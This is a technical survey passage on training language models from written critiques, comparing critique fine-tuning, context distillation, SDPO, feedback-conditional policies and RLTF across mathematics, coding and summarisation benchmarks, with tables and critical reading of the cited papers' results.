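This is surprising for a model trained only on critiques. If it answered better because it had learned to find mistakes, we would expect it to find some of its own. Its own mistakes may be harder to find than those of others, but the result suggests that the model learned something else. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) also found that supervised training on critic data doesn't reliably produce a better judge. In its experiments with models that handle images and text, training on 113,000 examples didn't significantly improve performance on two tests of judging.

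### Six hundred critiques of one problem

The same group then reduced the data to a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025). Ten open models each wrote ten solutions, and seven commercial models critiqued every one. The researchers removed incorrect or inconsistent critiques and kept 600, averaging 614 tokens each.

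As a control, the researchers had the same seven commercial models write 700 solutions to the problem and trained on 600 correct ones. They also trained on solutions to 40,900 different problems and took results for reinforcement learning on one problem from an earlier study. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No fine-tuning | 600 correct solutions | Solutions to 40,900 problems | Reinforcement learning, one problem | 600 critiques |
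|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | – | 36.0 |

Training on critiques did about as well as reinforcement learning and took much less computing. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 5 GPU-hours of training on critiques, compared with over 120 for reinforcement learning to reach similar accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The 5 GPU-hours don't include the computing that seven commercial models used to write the critiques.

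A single problem about sails can't teach a model much mathematics. The researchers propose that the training "unleashes" abilities the model already has. That fits the results, in which the same recipe raised accuracy by 14.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 4.2 for Llama. The paper also cites research in which random or incorrect rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math but not models from other families, so Qwen's abilities may be unusually easy to bring out.

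Some of the apparent gain may come from how the researchers tested the untrained models. Another group tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B more carefully and measured 32.2% before training instead of 27.3%, which would reduce the gain from critiques to a still substantial 10 points.

The filter for incorrect critiques doesn't seem to have been very strict. The paper's example of a training critique approves a solution that finds $V^3=2048$ and concludes that the wind speed $V$ is 12 miles per hour. In checking this answer, the critique calculates $1728\times4/256$ as 32 instead of 27. The wind speed should be about 12.7 miles per hour.

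The researchers repeated the experiment with three other problems. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 36.3% to 42.2% and was highest with the sail problem. They suggest that moderately difficult problems work best because they produce a mix of right and wrong solutions to criticise. This seems plausible, although only one of their four problems was moderately difficult.

### Why writing critiques might improve answers

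Training on GPT-4o's critiques worked better than training on its answers, so the lead over imitation can't be explained by a stronger model having written the training text. Even critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini (52.0%) did slightly better than GPT-4o's answers (50.4%), though the critic's ability does affect the size of the gain. Extra length doesn't explain the lead either, since the shorter critiques still beat GPT-4o's answers by 4.8 points.

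Using solutions from several models seems to help, at least when training on a single problem. When one model wrote all 100 solutions to the sail problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.6% or 38.7% after training, depending on which model wrote them. When ten models wrote the solutions, it averaged 42.2%. So using ten models instead of one accounts for about 4 of the 15 points gained over the untrained model.

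Variety also makes the control in the one-problem experiment less informative. The control trains on 600 correct solutions to the same question, all with much the same working, while the critique data contains 100 different solutions as inputs and critiques that vary with them. The repetitive control could therefore explain much of the 19-point gap between critiques and solutions for the 7-billion-parameter model. The control does show that not just any text about the problem from those seven commercial models would have produced the gain.

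The hardest explanation to rule out is that a mathematical critique often contains a demonstration of how to solve the problem. In the earlier problem about a film's profit, for example, a critic might write that the answer ignores the cost of making the film, so the correct profit is $448,000. A model that learns to write this critique is also learning to solve the problem.

In the one-problem experiment, the critics had explicit instructions to give the correct solution whenever the student was wrong. The critics in the larger experiment had no such instructions, but checking a calculation usually means redoing it. GPT-4o's critique of the quadratic equation, for example, redoes the whole calculation. A model trained on the critique loss $-\log p(f\mid c,x_0)$ can therefore learn much of what it would learn from a corrected solution.

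Training on critiques worked better than training on GPT-4o's own answers, but that doesn't settle this, because a critique could be a better kind of demonstration. GPT-4o might solve more problems correctly when it has an attempt to check, or its critiques might demonstrate checking as well as solving. Neither of the two papers removes the correct working from the critiques and trains on what remains. To separate the effect of criticism from that of demonstration, researchers would need critiques that identify and explain each mistake without giving the correct step or answer. They could compare these with corrected solutions written by the same critic from the same student answers.

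Critique fine-tuning may also do less damage than imitation. The model is never trained to answer in GPT-4o's style, so it may keep more of its own way of solving problems. This would help explain why training on critiques beat training on answers in so many comparisons, especially for the Qwen models, which were already good at mathematics. But it can't explain why the models trained on critiques became better than they were before that training.

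### Critiques without a stronger teacher

By 2026, researchers had tested the method on models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* reports that training on the original WebInstruct critiques lowered one such model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 55.6% to 44.8%. These critiques are short, and the researchers conclude that training on short reasoning harms a model that relies on long reasoning. The one-problem paper also reports mixed results from its method on models that were already strong at reasoning.

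The 2026 study then had each model write its own critiques, with full chains of reasoning. A critique entered the training set only if it reached the correct answer. As a control, the researchers trained copies of each model on an equal number of its own correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science.

| Model | Before | Own correct solutions | Own critiques |
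|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 1.5B) | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 7B) | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 14B) | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

This is a fairer comparison than the ones with GPT-4o, because the same model wrote both kinds of text at similar length and the researchers checked both for correctness. All four models still scored higher after training on critiques than on solutions, but only by 0.8 to 2.6 points. When the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training text, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.2% on the 2024 AIME after training on critiques and 59.2% after training on solutions, a difference of less than one problem.

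The results show that a stronger teacher isn't necessary, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model. Demonstrations of correct solutions may still be, because when the original answer was wrong, the critique had to reach the right answer to pass the filter, so these critiques contained corrected solutions. Critiques of wrong answers produced most of the gain. Trained on 1,000 of them and no critiques of right answers, the model averaged 60.8%, compared with 61.7% for the best mixture.

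### Programming and logic

One test in programming used critiques that didn't have to contain a correct solution. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (September 2026), Light, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on explanations of its own attempts to fix problems in real software. After each attempt, the model wrote a short paragraph about an important decision, the evidence for or against it and, where appropriate, a correction. The loss covered the explanation and any reasoning the model wrote before it, but no part of the attempt. The updated model then made new attempts and explained those.

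After 20 updates with the explanation method, the model solved 49.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an attempt for doing better than other attempts at the same task, reached 48.0% after 40 updates, only six tasks fewer. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO raised accuracy from 23.9% to 25.3%. The paper gives two different figures for the explanation method, 26.8% and 29.0%.

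The model wrote the explanations itself, and they were not filtered for quality. The score was also 49.2% when the model wasn't told whether its attempt had passed the final tests, though it could still see the results of any tests it had run during the attempt. A short paragraph might describe what the model should have done, but it rarely contains a complete working program, so the demonstration explanation is less convincing here than in mathematics.

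The researchers also tested which parts of the explanations mattered. They doubled the weight of one kind of content at a time, made a single training update, and tested the model on 64 of the training problems. The solve rate was 50.6% with equal weights, 54.4% with extra weight on corrections, and 54.2% with extra weight on evidence, meaning statements about what went wrong and why. So corrections seem no more useful than evidence. But each figure has a standard error of about two points if the attempts are independent. Doubling the weight of corrections is also a much weaker test than removing them.

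The paper's claim that the model learned to solve tasks it previously could not is less well supported. The untrained model failed all 64 attempts at each of two such tasks, and after training on explanations, it solved them 1.75% and 3.29% of the time. But a model that already succeeded at those rates would fail 64 times in a row about 32% and 12% of the time, respectively, so the untrained model may already have been able to solve both tasks.

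Reinforcement learning can instead reward a model for the verdict its critique reaches. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to judge whether programs were correct and rewarded them only for the right verdict. No teacher provided correct programs or critiques to imitate. When these tasks replaced 20% of the ordinary training data, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 56.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers had used the same benchmark to choose the best version of the model, so the scores are probably a little high. They also report that training on critique tasks alone made models worse at writing complete solutions.

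The one-problem method also worked on three logic tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. Training on critiques of one problem from each task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 10.5% to 26.8%, compared with 15.9% for training on solutions. But the gains depended little on the content of the problems. Critiques of a problem about causes raised accuracy on DisambiguationQA, a task about unclear references, from 5.0% to 25.0%, while critiques of a DisambiguationQA problem raised it to 24.2%. The model may have learned to analyze problems more carefully in general, or it may have become better at finishing its answers in the expected form.

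### Style and harmlessness

There is less evidence on qualities such as style, which are closer to what people criticise in summaries. The best comes from a second experiment by Light and colleagues, who asked the model after a successful attempt to explain how it could have solved the task more directly. Training on these explanations, without a length penalty, led to later attempts with 13.1% fewer turns and 11.7% fewer tokens than training on the ordinary ones. Critiques can therefore change how a model works as well as how often it succeeds, even when the model never trains on an example of the shorter style.

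In the original experiment, Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on general instructions. After training on critiques, it scored 6.49 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.38 after training on GPT-4o's answers. But MT-Bench includes mathematics and reasoning questions, and the paper doesn't give separate scores for the other questions. On IF_Eval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions, the model trained on critiques scored only slightly higher under strict marking, at 33.5% compared with 32.5%.

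Neither of the two critique fine-tuning papers tests harmlessness, and there is reason to doubt that their results would carry over. In mathematics, a model often gives a wrong answer because it can't find the right one, and a critique can show it how. Anthropic's helpful-only model could already write that hacking into a neighbour's wifi invades their privacy, yet it gave the user instructions for doing it. It needed to change how it responded to such requests, and more practice at writing critiques might not make it refuse.

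It is also unclear whether human critiques would work as targets. Models wrote all the critiques in these experiments, and those for the sail problem averaged over 600 tokens. The human critiques of summaries averaged 20 tokens, and one like "It leaves out that she has already moved out" doesn't show how to write the summary.

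## Showing the critique to a teacher and training the student without it

A model can often write a better summary with a critique in its prompt than without one. Self-distillation uses this difference to train the model. The same model serves as the teacher, with the critique in its prompt, and as the student, without it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student isn't trained to write critiques and doesn't need one at test time.

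### Context distillation and ILF

This kind of training began with fixed prompts. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted a model to behave as if it always had a certain prompt, without using up the limited amount of text it can read at once. Fine-tuning on the prompt would make the model more likely to write text like the prompt, when the aim was a model that responds to it. Their alternative, context distillation, trains the model without the prompt to match what the original model does with it. For an extra text $t$, the loss as given in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) is

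$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid t,c),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the one in training.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, used this method to teach a model task instructions. Without the instructions, the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The teacher scored 43.4 with the instructions.

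They also tried explanations of why example answers were right or wrong, which resemble critiques. Across ten tasks, the student tended to gain more from training when the explanations had helped the teacher more (a correlation of 0.75). The researchers had chosen five tasks where explanations helped the teacher most and five where they helped little, which probably inflated the correlation. But the student's gain must depend somewhat on the teacher's, because a teacher that doesn't benefit from an explanation has no improvement to pass on.

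In ILF, the extra text is the draft and the critique. Putting them in place of $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c,x_0,f),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\big)=\text{constant}-\sum_{x_1}p(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)\log\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)$$

This sum over every possible summary is too large to compute, but a developer can sample one refined summary $x_1$ from the teacher and train on $-\log\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)$, which is ILF's loss. ILF is therefore context distillation with a single sampled output as the target, with two differences. It picks the best of several samples, and its summary experiments used different models as the teacher (FeedME) and the student (GPT-3). *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats fine-tuning on successful rewrites as a special case of its self-distillation method, RLTF-SD.

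Snell and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's token probabilities because a single sample loses information. If the teacher would begin its summary with "I" 60% of the time and "After" 40%, one sample teaches the student about only one of those openings, while matching the probabilities teaches it about both.

Critiques are also harder to distil than fixed prompts. The student can absorb a fixed prompt completely because it is the same for every input. But a critique applies to one draft, so the student can learn to act as though it had read the critique only if something in the post makes that critique predictable.

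### Rescoring the student's own attempt

In ILF and in the work of Snell and colleagues, the student trains on text that the teacher writes. The student learns to continue from the teacher's beginnings but gets no practice continuing from its own, which may contain mistakes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes without the extra text, and the teacher only scores what the student wrote.

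Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, does the same with feedback on the student's attempt:

1. The model reads a question $c$ and writes an attempt $x_0$.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message from running a program.
3. The same model, now with the feedback in its prompt, goes through the attempt without writing anything new. At each position it computes the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
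4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards the ones it computed with the feedback.

The loss is

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x_{0,<t}),\;\bar\pi(\cdot\mid c,f,x_{0,<t})\big)$$

The bar over the teacher's $\pi$ means training treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. In practice the researchers used a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, which made training more stable.

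In the paper's example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which in Python includes $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The table uses invented probabilities for three tokens of the attempt. SDPO's signal is the logarithm of the ratio between each token's probability with feedback and its probability without it. The last column shows the signal from GRPO, which learns only from rewards, assuming that one of four attempts at the question succeeded and this one failed.

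| Token in the attempt | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO's signal | GRPO's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 | −0.25 |
| `1` (after the plus sign) | 0.99 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.25 |

GRPO penalises every token equally, including the correct ones, while SDPO puts nearly all the penalty on the plus sign. The final `1` receives little of it because the teacher scores each token given the ones before it, and `1` is a natural continuation of `n +`.

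Suppose the only alternative to the plus sign is a closing bracket, which goes from a probability of 0.10 without feedback to 0.80 with it. The loss at this position is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx1.15$$

One gradient step of size 1 on the two tokens' logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) lowers the plus sign's probability from 90% to about 83% and raises the bracket's from 10% to about 17%. So the loss also specifies which token should replace the wrong one.

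### Results against reward-only training

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench. They also tested whether the model got worse at other tasks, such as following instructions and creative writing.

| Training method | LiveCodeBench | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
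| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. It seems the model was trained on the same 131 problems it was tested on, with half of the unit tests held back. This makes the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5%, rather unfair, but all three trained models had the same advantage.

The second row is the closest to ILF. The model answered again with the feedback in its prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answers that succeeded. This worked slightly better than GRPO but 6.1 points worse than SDPO. The fine-tuning targets came from the initial model, whereas SDPO's teacher improves during training. But SDPO with a teacher frozen at the start also reached 48.8%, so the teacher's improvement doesn't seem to explain the gap.

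SDPO's advantage over GRPO came partly from the feedback and partly from assigning credit to individual tokens. Averaging its signals into one score for each attempt made SDPO perform worse, but it still beat GRPO.

The feedback wasn't always a critique, though. The standard prompt shows the teacher a successful attempt at the problem if the model has made one, and an error message only if it hasn't. The researchers compared different kinds of feedback after 60 training steps.

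| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Successful attempt, if there was one | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both kinds of feedback | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both kinds of feedback and the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Error messages alone were less useful than correct answers, but adding them to correct answers raised the student's accuracy by 5.7 points. They probably help most on problems the model hasn't solved yet, where there is no correct answer to show.

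In SDPO, putting the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy because it biased the teacher towards repeating that attempt. Unlike ILF's refinement model, the teacher doesn't need the attempt in its prompt, since the attempt is already the text it scores.

On science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score, the teacher saw successful attempts but no error messages. SDPO averaged about 70% across two models, compared with 67% for GRPO. Since the teacher saw no critiques, the improvement shows the value of token-level credit rather than of written feedback.

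### Single tokens and whole answers

Fine-tuning on a rewritten answer gives every token equal weight, but SDPO changes the student mainly where the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. SDPO also doesn't need a successful rewrite, whereas the code version of ILF learns nothing from a problem until some rewrite passes the tests. For example, the SDPO teacher may assign a low probability to an incorrect plus sign even if it can't write a correct program.

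The difference matters most on hard problems. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO to single problems at test time, including nine that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in a growing conversation. On 78% of the problems, the initial model never succeeded with feedback in its prompt, so ILF would have had no first-round targets for them. The researchers left out problems that none of the methods solved, so these percentages are a poor guide to hard problems in general.

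An omission is harder to correct this way. The draft "My boyfriend and I keep fighting about money. Should I leave him?" has no token for the missing fact. After reading the critique, the teacher might lower the probability of the full stop after "money" and raise that of "and", which could begin "and I moved out". But it then scores the rest of the draft as written. The student learns where a better summary might diverge from the draft, and has to learn how to continue from later attempts that diverge there. A refined summary shows it the whole sentence. Hübotter and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work, so it isn't clear that SDPO's advantage would carry over to summaries, where most critiques concern missing information.

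### Keeping the feedback in the prompt

Other methods have no separate teacher. They train the model with feedback in its prompt, and users then prompt it with the feedback they want the output to deserve.

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) trains a model on texts that each contain two outputs, with a label before each output. For example, "A worse summary:" might come before the draft and "a good summary:" before a better one. The researchers compute the loss on the outputs and mask the labels, so the model reads the labels without learning to write them. Their formula covers both outputs, although they write elsewhere that they averaged the loss over the last one only. Since the worse output sometimes comes last, the model learns to write some poor outputs either way. But it learns to write them after a label that marks them as poor,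 and at test time the user asks for a "Good" answer instead.

Judges preferred summaries from Chain of Hindsight in 45.3% of comparisons with RLHF and those from RLHF in 30.8%, with the rest tied. This is weak evidence for written critiques, because the feedback consisted of fixed phrases generated from ratings. When Liu and colleagues compared these phrases with bare good-or-bad labels, 74.3% of comparisons were ties. The phrases won 15.1% and the labels 10.6% according to the paper's table, or 14.1% and 11.6% according to its text. The phrases contained nothing specific to a particular summary, so they could hardly have helped much more. With small models, Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

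Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used feedback written for each response. Their feedback-conditional policy reads the feedback first, between two markers, followed by the question. Its target is the response that received the feedback:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c,f)$$

This is roughly critique fine-tuning in reverse, and it needs no refined output. The model that minimises this loss satisfies Bayes' rule:

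$$\pi_\theta(x_0\mid c,f)\propto p(x_0\mid c)\,p(f\mid c,x_0)$$

Suppose a model mentions the woman's move in 40% of its summaries. A critic writes "Covers everything important" for 90% of the summaries that mention it and 10% of those that don't. With this praise in the prompt, the trained model should mention the move in $0.36/(0.36+0.06)$, or about 86%, of its summaries.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, using feedback from GPT-5-nano. In a second stage, the model wrote new responses with praise in its prompt, received fresh feedback on them, and trained on the results. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

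| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
| Critique fine-tuning on this feedback | 9.1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses only | 30.4 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 38.4 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7 |

The first stage did slightly worse than discarding the wrong responses, so this result gives no evidence that learning from criticised responses adds any benefit. After the second stage, the method matched GRPO. Critique fine-tuning made the model much worse, probably because the feedback was brief and general, unlike the critiques GPT-4o wrote for Wang and colleagues.

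According to the paper, the method works without verifiers, scores or data filtering. It doesn't use a score as its training objective, but for the first stage the researchers selected one correct and one incorrect response to each problem and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which feedback counted as positive.

The trained model's accuracy depends heavily on the feedback in its prompt. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% with the feedback "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion" and 17.1% with feedback that called the response incoherent and incomplete. The untrained model scored 63.8%. Users would normally want the positive feedback, so a developer could insert it automatically.

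Praise can also have side effects. When the prompts in the second stage asked for conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, GPT-5-nano praised them, and training on that praise made later answers even shorter. The researchers had to remove feedback about length to keep training stable.

### Reading the critique only during training

Critique-guided distillation gives the student the critique during training but not at test time. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a student model answers a question, and a larger teacher model criticises the answer and writes a refined one. The student then trains on

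$$-\log p(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)$$

Although this loss trains the model to refine a draft, the researchers test it on the question alone, so the method relies on transfer.

They trained two students on 100,000 questions from WebInstruct. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and, for Llama, three tests of general reasoning.

| Training target | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, general | S1.1 3B, maths |
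|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.3 | 29.9 | 39.7 |
| Teacher's own answers | 43.7 | 31.9 | 41.7 |
| Teacher's critiques | 41.5 | 32.4 | 38.9 |
| Refined answers, with draft and critique as input | 46.9 | 36.7 | 46.1 |

The paper gives an average of 35.4 for the untrained S1.1 model, but the model's five scores average 39.7, so its gain is 6.4 points instead of the reported 10.7.

Training on refined answers beat training on critiques by 5.4 and 7.2 points in mathematics. It also did less damage to instruction following. On IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, Llama scored 76.9% before training, 76.1% after critique-guided distillation, and 55.6% after training on 50,000 critiques from GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues hadn't seen such a drop, but they had started from a model without instruction tuning, which had less instruction-following ability to lose.

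To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 examples, varying the critiques but keeping the drafts and refined answers the same. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Critique in the input | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the draft | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| A fixed general phrase | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
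| Written for another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Relevant critiques did best on all three tests. Since the targets were identical, the critique must have helped in some way beyond leading to a better answer. But relevant critiques beat a fixed phrase by only 1.5 points on MATH-500, two problems out of 40 on AMC23, and about one out of 30 on AIME24. The paper also reports that removing critiques caused a relative drop of up to 114%. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100%, so this is presumably the difference divided by the lower score.

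The researchers think the student internalises the process of correcting errors. Another possibility is that a critique makes the refined answer easier to predict, so training disturbs the model less. Gradients were 27% smaller with critiques in the input, which is consistent with this explanation. The model's answers to AIME problems also grew from 477 words to 2,110, and longer reasoning may account for some of the gains.

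The experiment did not test ILF's approach of training on the refined answers with only the question as input. The "teacher's own answers" it used came from the question alone, without a draft or a critique. So it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from showing the student the critique and how much from having better targets.

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model trained to follow critiques may also follow bad ones. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues got the best results when half of the drafts were already correct. They take this as a sign that the student learned to judge critiques rather than simply follow them.

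### Weak teachers and missing information

A model can teach itself only if the extra text improves its performance. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, add that the teacher should stay close to the student. They used demonstrations as the extra text. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time with a demonstration in its prompt. This teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

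A critique usually contains less of the answer than a demonstration does, and weak models make less use of critiques. In the SDPO experiments, SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank with smaller Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing the two methods' signals, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

The teacher can also get worse during training, because it shares the student's parameters. When Hübotter and colleagues let the teacher change with the student without constraint, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. When they updated the teacher slowly or kept it close to the initial model, accuracy peaked at 49% to 51%.

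A good teacher creates a different problem if the critique gives it information that isn't in the student's input. Suppose a critic adds a fact from outside the post, such as that the woman moved out in March. The teacher will write "March", but the student can't tell from the post which month is right, so training makes it more likely to guess one. ILF has the same weakness, because the student could match a refined summary that says "March" only by guessing.

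In mathematics, the extra text is often a full solution. A teacher that has seen the solution has little need to check its work, so it gives low probability to words like "Wait", and the student learns to skip checks that it still needs. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that such training can suppress verification and self-correction in models that reason at length. Robert and Qader's review of the field, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), reports losses of up to 17% on such models and describes the main failure as collapse, in which the model uses a narrower and narrower range of reasoning. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) and *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) list other problems, including a bias towards the supplied solution and badly calibrated confidence.

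Most of this evidence concerns complete solutions, and a critique that only points out a fault should reveal less of the answer. But SDPO's teacher often sees a successful attempt, and its students write much shorter answers. On one chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong, while the model trained with SDPO used 764 tokens and got it right. Hübotter and colleagues see this as more efficient reasoning, and accuracy rose in most of their tests. But rechecking less could lower accuracy on harder problems, where a first line of reasoning is more likely to be wrong.

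## Predicting the critique or imitating the correction: a direct comparison

Training on critiques and training on corrected outputs have mostly been tested in separate experiments, with different models, tasks and critics. Song and colleagues tested both in one setting, which they call reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). RLTF-SD (self-distillation) trains a model to imitate the answers it gives after reading a critique, while RLTF-FM (feedback modelling) trains it to predict the critique. Both methods are judged on the model's first attempt, with no critique in the prompt.

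The trained model was Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, wrote the critiques. Llama made eight attempts at each question, and Qwen commented on an attempt in under 200 words, giving hints and ending with a verdict. Llama then wrote a new answer with its attempt and the critique in the prompt. If the attempt was already right, the exchange normally ended there. Each answer also received a reward, based on correctness for puzzles and mathematics and on a model's judgement for creative writing.

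A program generated the three kinds of puzzle. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out which of five characters always lie. In Binary Matrix, it finds the distance from each cell of a small grid to the nearest zero. In Shortest Path, it finds a route through a grid with blocked cells, or answers "infeasible" if there is none.

In one Shortest Path example, the model wrongly answered "infeasible". The critique located the mistake by noting that moving down from the second cell was allowed, but it also revealed the answer by listing every cell on the way to the destination. The second attempt, "right, down, down, down", was correct.

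### Imitating the second attempt

The teacher in RLTF-SD writes a complete new answer, like ILF's refinement model and unlike the teacher in SDPO. For a question $c$ with $N$ second attempts $x_1^i$, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(R(x_1^i)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_1^i\mid c),\qquad b=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(x_0^j)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b$, the baseline, is the average reward of the first attempts. A second attempt that scores above the baseline becomes more likely as an answer to the question alone, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

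GRPO would normally compare the second attempts with their own average. If all eight succeeded, they would all equal the average and the model would learn nothing from them. With second attempts that succeed 95% of the time, this would happen for about two-thirds of questions, since $0.95^8\approx0.66$, so the training signal would disappear where critiques work best. Using the first attempts as the baseline preserves the signal until the model no longer needs the critique.

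The table shows the weight that each correct and each wrong second attempt gets in three invented cases, assuming every first attempt leads to a second one. The ILF column is ordinary fine-tuning on correct second attempts, and the last column is RLTF-SD.

| First attempts correct | Second attempts correct | ILF (correct / wrong) | Second-attempt average (correct / wrong) | First-attempt average (correct / wrong) |
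|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1 / 0 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 / – | 0 / – | 0.5 / – |
| 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 / 0 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 0.25 / −0.75 |

ILF-style fine-tuning is the special case in which the baseline is zero and the reward is either 0 or 1, so the model imitates only successful corrections. RLTF-SD does the same as long as all first attempts fail, as the first row shows. The two methods diverge as the model improves, because RLTF-SD puts less weight on questions the model can already answer and trains it away from failed corrections.

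Song and colleagues compared the variants on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, and plotted the results without giving final numbers. ILF-style fine-tuning did worse than both RLTF-SD and the variant that uses the second-attempt average, even though the latter learns nothing when every correction succeeds. This suggests that ignoring failed corrections hurts ILF. The ILF-style method in this comparison also ran alongside reinforcement learning and received fresh attempts and critiques throughout training, which the original summary experiments mostly lacked.

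### Why the importance weights had to go

The second attempts come from a model that has read a critique, but the aim is to improve a model that hasn't. The standard correction is importance sampling, which also appears in the derivation of ILF. Each second attempt's contribution would be multiplied by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(x_1\mid c,x_0,f)}$$

With these weights, the update would point, on average, exactly towards more success on first attempts.

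The weights are unusable in practice. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the two log probabilities differed by an average of 0.13 per token and 142 over a whole answer, which is a factor of about $10^{62}$ in probability. Since the samples come from the model given the critique, nearly every weight would be close to zero, and the update would depend on rare exceptions that might never appear. Limiting the size of the weights still left training unstable, and dropping them worked best.

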